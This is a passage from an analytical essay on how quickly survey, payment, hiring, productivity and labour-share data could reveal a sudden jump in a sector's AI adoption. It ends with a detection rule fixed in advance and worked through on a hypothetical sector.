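A second wave can also be a real jump. If agents spread with an r of 3 instead of 1, the total goes from 30% in year 7 to 32% in year 8 and 50% in year 9. The rise in year 9 equals more than seven years of growth at the previous year's pace. A single improvement in AI that makes agents worthwhile for many firms could cause such a rise, so an analyst shouldn't dismiss a break just because a second curve explains it.

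Fitting both curves to the total requires six parameters, and early data provide little information about the second ceiling. Asking about chatbots and agents separately would let an analyst follow each wave directly.

The Goldman Sachs survey in The Tribune shows how far agent use can lag behind chatbot use. Among graduates of the bank's small-business programme, who are not typical owners, AI use rose from 56% in July 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. Of those using AI in 2026, 86% relied on standalone chatbots and only 18% used agents. If all the other AI users adopted agents within a year, overall AI use would still be 86%.

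## Which series would reveal a jump first

The detection delay is the time from a real change to the date on which the published data justify saying that it happened. Adoption first has to affect whatever the series measures. Enough readings then have to accumulate to rule out noise, and somebody has to publish the last of them. For a series with one reading every h weeks,

delay = time to effect + n × h + publication lag

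where n is the number of readings needed. A fortnightly series that responds at once, needs five readings and comes out three weeks later has a delay of 13 weeks. An annual series that also responds at once, needs two readings and comes out nine months later has a delay of 33 months.

### How quickly each series comes out

Lags in the table run from the end of the period covered. The lags for job postings, job openings, prices, output, productivity and labour shares are approximate and follow the usual US release calendars, which a government shutdown can disrupt.

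| Series | Frequency | Publication lag | What a jump could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Every two weeks | 2 to 4 weeks | Share of firms using AI or planning to |
| Business spending on AI | Monthly, partly weekly | 10 to 14 days | Share of firms paying, amount per employee |
| AI companies' usage reports | Irregular | A month or more | Tasks that people give to AI |
| Job postings | Daily | About a week | Planned hiring |
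| Payroll records | Monthly | 1 to 2 months | Headcount and pay by age and occupation |
| Job openings survey | Monthly | About 5 weeks | Openings, hires and layoffs |
| Producer prices | Monthly | About 2 weeks | Prices charged |
| Output by industry | Quarterly | About 3 months | Real output |
| Productivity by industry | Quarterly or annual | 3 months or more | Output per hour |
| Labour share by industry | Annual | 9 months or more | Workers' part of income |

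Sources disagree about how long BTOS results take to be published. Boettcher (2024) gives two weeks in *Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)*, a webinar for librarians, while the AEA Committee on Economic Statistics gives about a month. One of Boettcher's charts uses figures dated 3 November 2024 from a release of 21 November, a gap of 18 days. More detailed answers take longer. The U.S. Census Bureau finished collecting its supplementary questions on AI on 8 February 2026 and announced the results on 7 May.

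The official employment report, which gives monthly job counts by industry, is about as fast as BTOS. MNI (2025), a financial news service, lists a reference date of 12 November 2024 and a release date of 6 December. Quarterly productivity for a sector is slower. Soto and colleagues calculate it from BEA's output figures and monthly data on hours, so they can't update it until BEA publishes.

BTOS results come out quickly, but Boettcher warns that the Census Bureau doesn't edit or correct the answers, and that it puts businesses active in more than one sector into a separate category. A conglomerate that adopted AI in all its businesses at once might therefore not change the figures for any sector.

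### Spending and usage data

Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes monthly figures on the share of its business customers that pay for AI. Its *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported November 2025 figures by 10 December. In September 2026, 79.9% of its customers in the information sector paid for AI, as did 73.7% in finance and 43.2% in construction. Changes in these shares are more useful than their levels for detecting a jump. The largest change from August in any of the seven sectors listed was 1.9 points, in construction, so a rise of five points in a month would stand out.

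A jump in Ramp's AI adoption rate might not be real. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of firms, and their number grew during 2026 from more than 70,000 to more than 85,000. If 15,000 new customers used AI at a rate ten points higher than 70,000 old ones, the overall rate would rise by 1.8 points without any firm changing what it did. Ramp also revises its methods. Ramp (2025) reported a small fall in adoption in July 2025, and the next month the company changed its model to capture more kinds of AI spending.

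Another payment series, in JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, distinguishes firms that have ever paid for AI from those paying in a given period. The share that has ever paid can't fall when firms cancel their subscriptions, so it could help detect a jump in adoption but couldn't show that the jump had reversed. JPMorganChase also finds that businesses founded in 2025 reached 10% adoption within six months, while those founded in 2019 took over six years. Both groups must have reached 10% at roughly the same time, when good AI tools were on sale to everyone, so the gap isn't evidence of a dramatic acceleration.

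Firms' spending on AI depends on prices as well as use. Ramp tracks tokens, the small units of text for which AI suppliers charge, at a sample of its customers. Between the weeks ending 25 September and 23 October 2026, token use rose by 37.1% but spending rose by only 8.9%, which implies that the average price fell by about 21%. Ramp's price measure for OpenAI and Anthropic fell by more, 26.8%. If prices fell by that much, a sector could use 37% more AI without spending more.

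Usage figures from a single AI company have a further weakness, because its customers may be switching to or from a rival. In Ramp's sample, OpenAI's share of token spending fell from 44.2% to 35.1% in those four weeks. Given the growth in total spending, this means spending on OpenAI's models fell by about 14%, even though the number of OpenAI tokens rose by about 27%. Someone who saw only OpenAI's revenue from these firms could have wrongly concluded that the firms were giving up on AI.

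### The hypothetical sector, month by month

Suppose adoption in the hypothetical sector climbs steadily from 20% on 1 January to 50% by the end of June. Its earlier r was 0.4 a year, or about six percentage points a year at 20% adoption. At that r, the same rise would have taken roughly three and a half years. The next table shows when evidence would appear, assuming payment data cover a fair sample of the sector, demand for its products stays the same and firms hire less as soon as they need less labour.

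| Published | Series and period | Difference from earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | Share of firms paying for AI, January | +4.5 points |
| Early March | Hires, January | -25% |
| Mid-March | Share of firms paying for AI, February | +9 points |
| Early April | BTOS, fortnight to 11 March | +10 points |
| End of June | Productivity growth, first quarter | +6.2 points, annualised |
| August | Payroll headcount, June | -3% |
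| End of September | Productivity growth, second quarter | +6.2 points, annualised |
| Autumn of the next year | Labour share, first year | -1.4 points |

Adoption in the sector rises about two points further above its trend with each BTOS survey. If a year of earlier readings sets the trend and each reading has a standard error of 2 points, the 95% forecast band extends about 4.5 points on either side of the trend. The third, fourth and fifth readings of the year would probably all lie above the band, and an analyst would have them by early April, when adoption is about 35%. With a standard error of 3 points, this would take about a month longer.

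The BTOS question about plans could reveal a jump even sooner. If firms had decided in December to adopt AI by the summer, the first survey in January would show about 22% using it and 50% expecting to within six months. That 28-point gap would be far larger than any in November 2025, when the gap was below ten points in every sector. The figures would be published in early February, before the first payment data.

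In the earlier example, firms replace only three quarters of the staff who leave, so hiring falls by 25%. If a sector's monthly hires normally vary by 10% around their trend, average hiring over two such months would be about 3.5 standard errors below trend. But customers might buy so much more that hiring wouldn't fall at all.

Producer prices are published quickly but would probably be of little use for detecting a jump. Even if firms passed on their whole saving at once, prices would fall by only 0.3% a month relative to trend, and many service contracts fix prices for a year.

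Productivity growth is 6.2 points above trend in each of two quarters. If quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, the two-quarter average has a standard error of 2.8 points, so growth is about 2.2 standard errors above trend. That is enough to detect a break at a known date, but detecting one at an unknown date takes nearly 3. If the adoption survey had already shown a jump in the first of those quarters, an analyst could test for a productivity break at that date instead of searching the productivity figures for one.

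The labour share would be the slowest series to reveal a jump. If firms keep the whole saving, the share averages about 1.4 points below trend in the first year, because adoption is still rising for half of that year, and 1.8 points below in the second. With annual noise of 1 point, one year of data isn't enough to distinguish the fall from noise, but the two-year average is about 2.2 standard errors below trend. The second year's figure is published in the autumn of the year after, almost three years after the jump began. If customers get the saving instead, the share falls by only 0.7 points, and an analyst would typically need about nine years of data to detect it.

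### Use comes early, effects come late

The fastest series show that firms are using AI, but that use may be small. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it pays anything for AI in a month. Among firms that paid in September 2026, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee, while the top 10% typically spent $813 and the top 1% typically spent $9,568.

In the hypothetical sector, each adopter saves 10% of its labour, which is $600 a month per employee if an employee costs $6,000. A firm that spends $15.70 per employee would need to get back 38 times what it paid. This is possible, since a few good subscriptions might save a lot of time, but firms with savings on this scale probably spend more like the top tenth. A jump in adoption among median spenders would raise the adoption rate just as much as one among heavy spenders, but it might never affect productivity.

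Measures of how heavily firms use AI help to tell these cases apart. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced that its index would shift towards spending per employee, because the share of businesses using AI was approaching 100%. Median spending per employee among paying firms was $11.38 at that point and had risen by 38% by September. Spending alone can mislead, because firms had also begun to choose cheaper models. What firms buy may be more informative. Ramp uses cached tokens, which a model has already processed and can reuse, as a proxy for work by AI agents. On 30 November 2026, it reported that people still directed and supervised most of the AI work that businesses were paying for.

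Output, jobs and pay matter more, but other causes, such as interest rates or a new price index, can also move them. By the time an analyst has ruled those out, the change may be years old. It therefore makes sense to use the early series to identify when and where something happened, and the data on output, jobs and pay to find out whether it mattered.

### The Federal Reserve's sequence

Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve expect AI capability and cost to change first, then investment and adoption, then productivity and labour. This is a causal order, so the evidence may appear in a different order.

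Capability and cost do come first in both. But a better test score or a cheaper chip applies to every sector, so it can't show where a jump will happen. Most investment series have the same limitation. Spending on data centres shows that technology companies expect demand, but not whether it will come from banks or hospitals. Some of the spending has nothing to do with AI. Only about a third of Amazon's gross property and equipment at the end of 2025 consisted of servers and networking equipment. A law firm can also adopt AI by subscription without investing in equipment.

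The price that firms pay for AI would be more useful, because it directly affects whether a firm reaches its adoption threshold. Soto and colleagues leave it out because suppliers keep many prices private and a fair comparison has to adjust for quality. Ramp's token prices partly fill the gap, but they are not adjusted for quality. A 27% fall in four weeks could mean that the same work had become cheaper or that firms were buying a different mix of models.

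In the last group, labour data should usually show a jump before productivity data, since hiring statistics appear monthly and need no deflator. Soto and colleagues describe labour effects as more immediate but uncertain, and cite early evidence that AI is affecting younger workers through slower hiring instead of layoffs. They suggest that a lasting change in exposed groups' employment, or a widening productivity gap between exposed and unexposed sectors, might signal a broader shift. They don't specify how large the change or gap would have to be, or how long it would have to last.

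### When the order reverses

Firms might stop hiring before they use any more AI. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, describes layoffs, lower pay and hiring freezes as separate ways AI could reduce labour income. Chen expects freezes to appear first but to be the hardest to detect at the time, because they consist of jobs that were never created. An analyst can only look for them by comparing the number of job postings with a forecast.

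The paper is a stress test of an economy under very rapid automation, and its data provide little support for any particular order. Across 22 groups of occupations, pay grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 where AI exposure was higher, but this was also true from 2015 to 2019. The difference between the periods was not statistically significant, and employment growth was unrelated to exposure. The randomised experiment that Frank and colleagues describe is also evidence against employers acting in anticipation, since those who learned what AI could do left their hiring plans unchanged. But the experiment tested the effect of information, and managers may react more strongly when a competitor cuts its staff.

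According to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), the Bureau wants BTOS to ask regularly how AI has affected a firm's total number of employees and its new employees. That would link AI use to hiring within the same firms every two weeks. But only firms that report using AI would get the questions, so a firm that stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, before using it, would not be asked.

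The order can also reverse when a sector's customers adopt AI. If companies start using AI to draft their own contracts, law firms lose revenue and hire fewer people, even though the firms' own use of AI hasn't changed. Chen expects something similar in consulting, insurance and financial advice, where part of firms' margin comes from how hard it is for customers to find and compare information. An analyst who waited for adoption in the sector to rise before looking at prices or jobs would miss this.

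Hiring could rise or fall when a sector adopts AI. Ramp reports hiring growth of 10.2% among firms that adopted AI heavily, and 12% for entry-level jobs. This may be because growing firms buy more AI, but a rule that tested only for falls in hiring would miss adoption that coincides with a rise.

### A rule fixed in advance

An analyst who chooses the series, the dates and the comparison after seeing the data can nearly always find something that looks like a jump. Chen guards against this by giving each prediction a condition that would count as failure. For example, the prediction that AI will hurt white-collar workers fails if exposed occupations have faster pay growth or lower unemployment than others through 2028. A rule for detecting a jump in a sector could work as follows:

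1. **Baseline.** Fit an S-curve to one year of BTOS readings for every sector, with the same wording throughout. Use several ceilings, such as 100%, 60% and 40%, leaving out any that the sector has already passed.
2. **Alert.** Raise an alert when three readings in a row lie above the 95% forecast band for every ceiling.
3. **Size.** Call it an adoption jump if, within a year of leaving the band, the average of six surveys has risen by as much as three years at the baseline r would bring, whichever ceiling we assume.
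4. **Comparison.** Subtract the change in similar but less exposed sectors. For finance or professional services, these could be wholesale trade and education and health services, which Soto and colleagues place in their middle group for AI exposure.
5. **Depth.** Check spending on AI per employee at the median paying firm, divided by the price of tokens. If it falls as adoption rises, the new adopters are probably using AI very little.
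6. **Effect.** Test the sector's productivity growth, minus that of the comparison sectors, over the two quarters that begin when adoption left the band. Require 1.96 standard errors.

The hypothetical sector would trigger the alert in early April. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, it would meet the size condition in data published in early August, and the productivity test could follow at the end of September. The result of that test depends heavily on how closely the sector moves with its comparison group. If the two are equally noisy and their correlation is 0.8, using the comparison raises the gain from 2.2 standard errors to about 3.5. If the correlation is 0.5, the gain stays at 2.2.

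The rule tests productivity instead of hiring because saving labour should eventually raise output per hour, whatever happens to demand. Testing both at the 5% level would nearly double the risk of a false alarm. If the productivity test fails, the adoption jump still counts, since reorganisation can delay the gain, but nobody should claim an economic effect yet.

Several findings would cancel or suspend the alert:

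- The Census Bureau changed the question or the sample at the same time, and there is no overlap to measure the effect. Allen notes that the sample resets every year, so this check matters even when the wording stays the same.
- The average of the next six surveys falls back inside the band, which would suggest that a few unusual panels caused the alert.
- Adoption in the comparison sectors rose just as much. There may still have been a jump, but it wasn't specific to the sector.
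- The share of firms paying for AI hasn't risen after two months. This should only suspend the alert, because firms may be using free tools or features that a supplier has added to software they already had.

In November 2025, the rule would have raised an alert in manufacturing within about six weeks, but the U.S. Census Bureau's wording change on the 17th would have cancelled it. The same change would also have cancelled the alert for a real jump that began that month.
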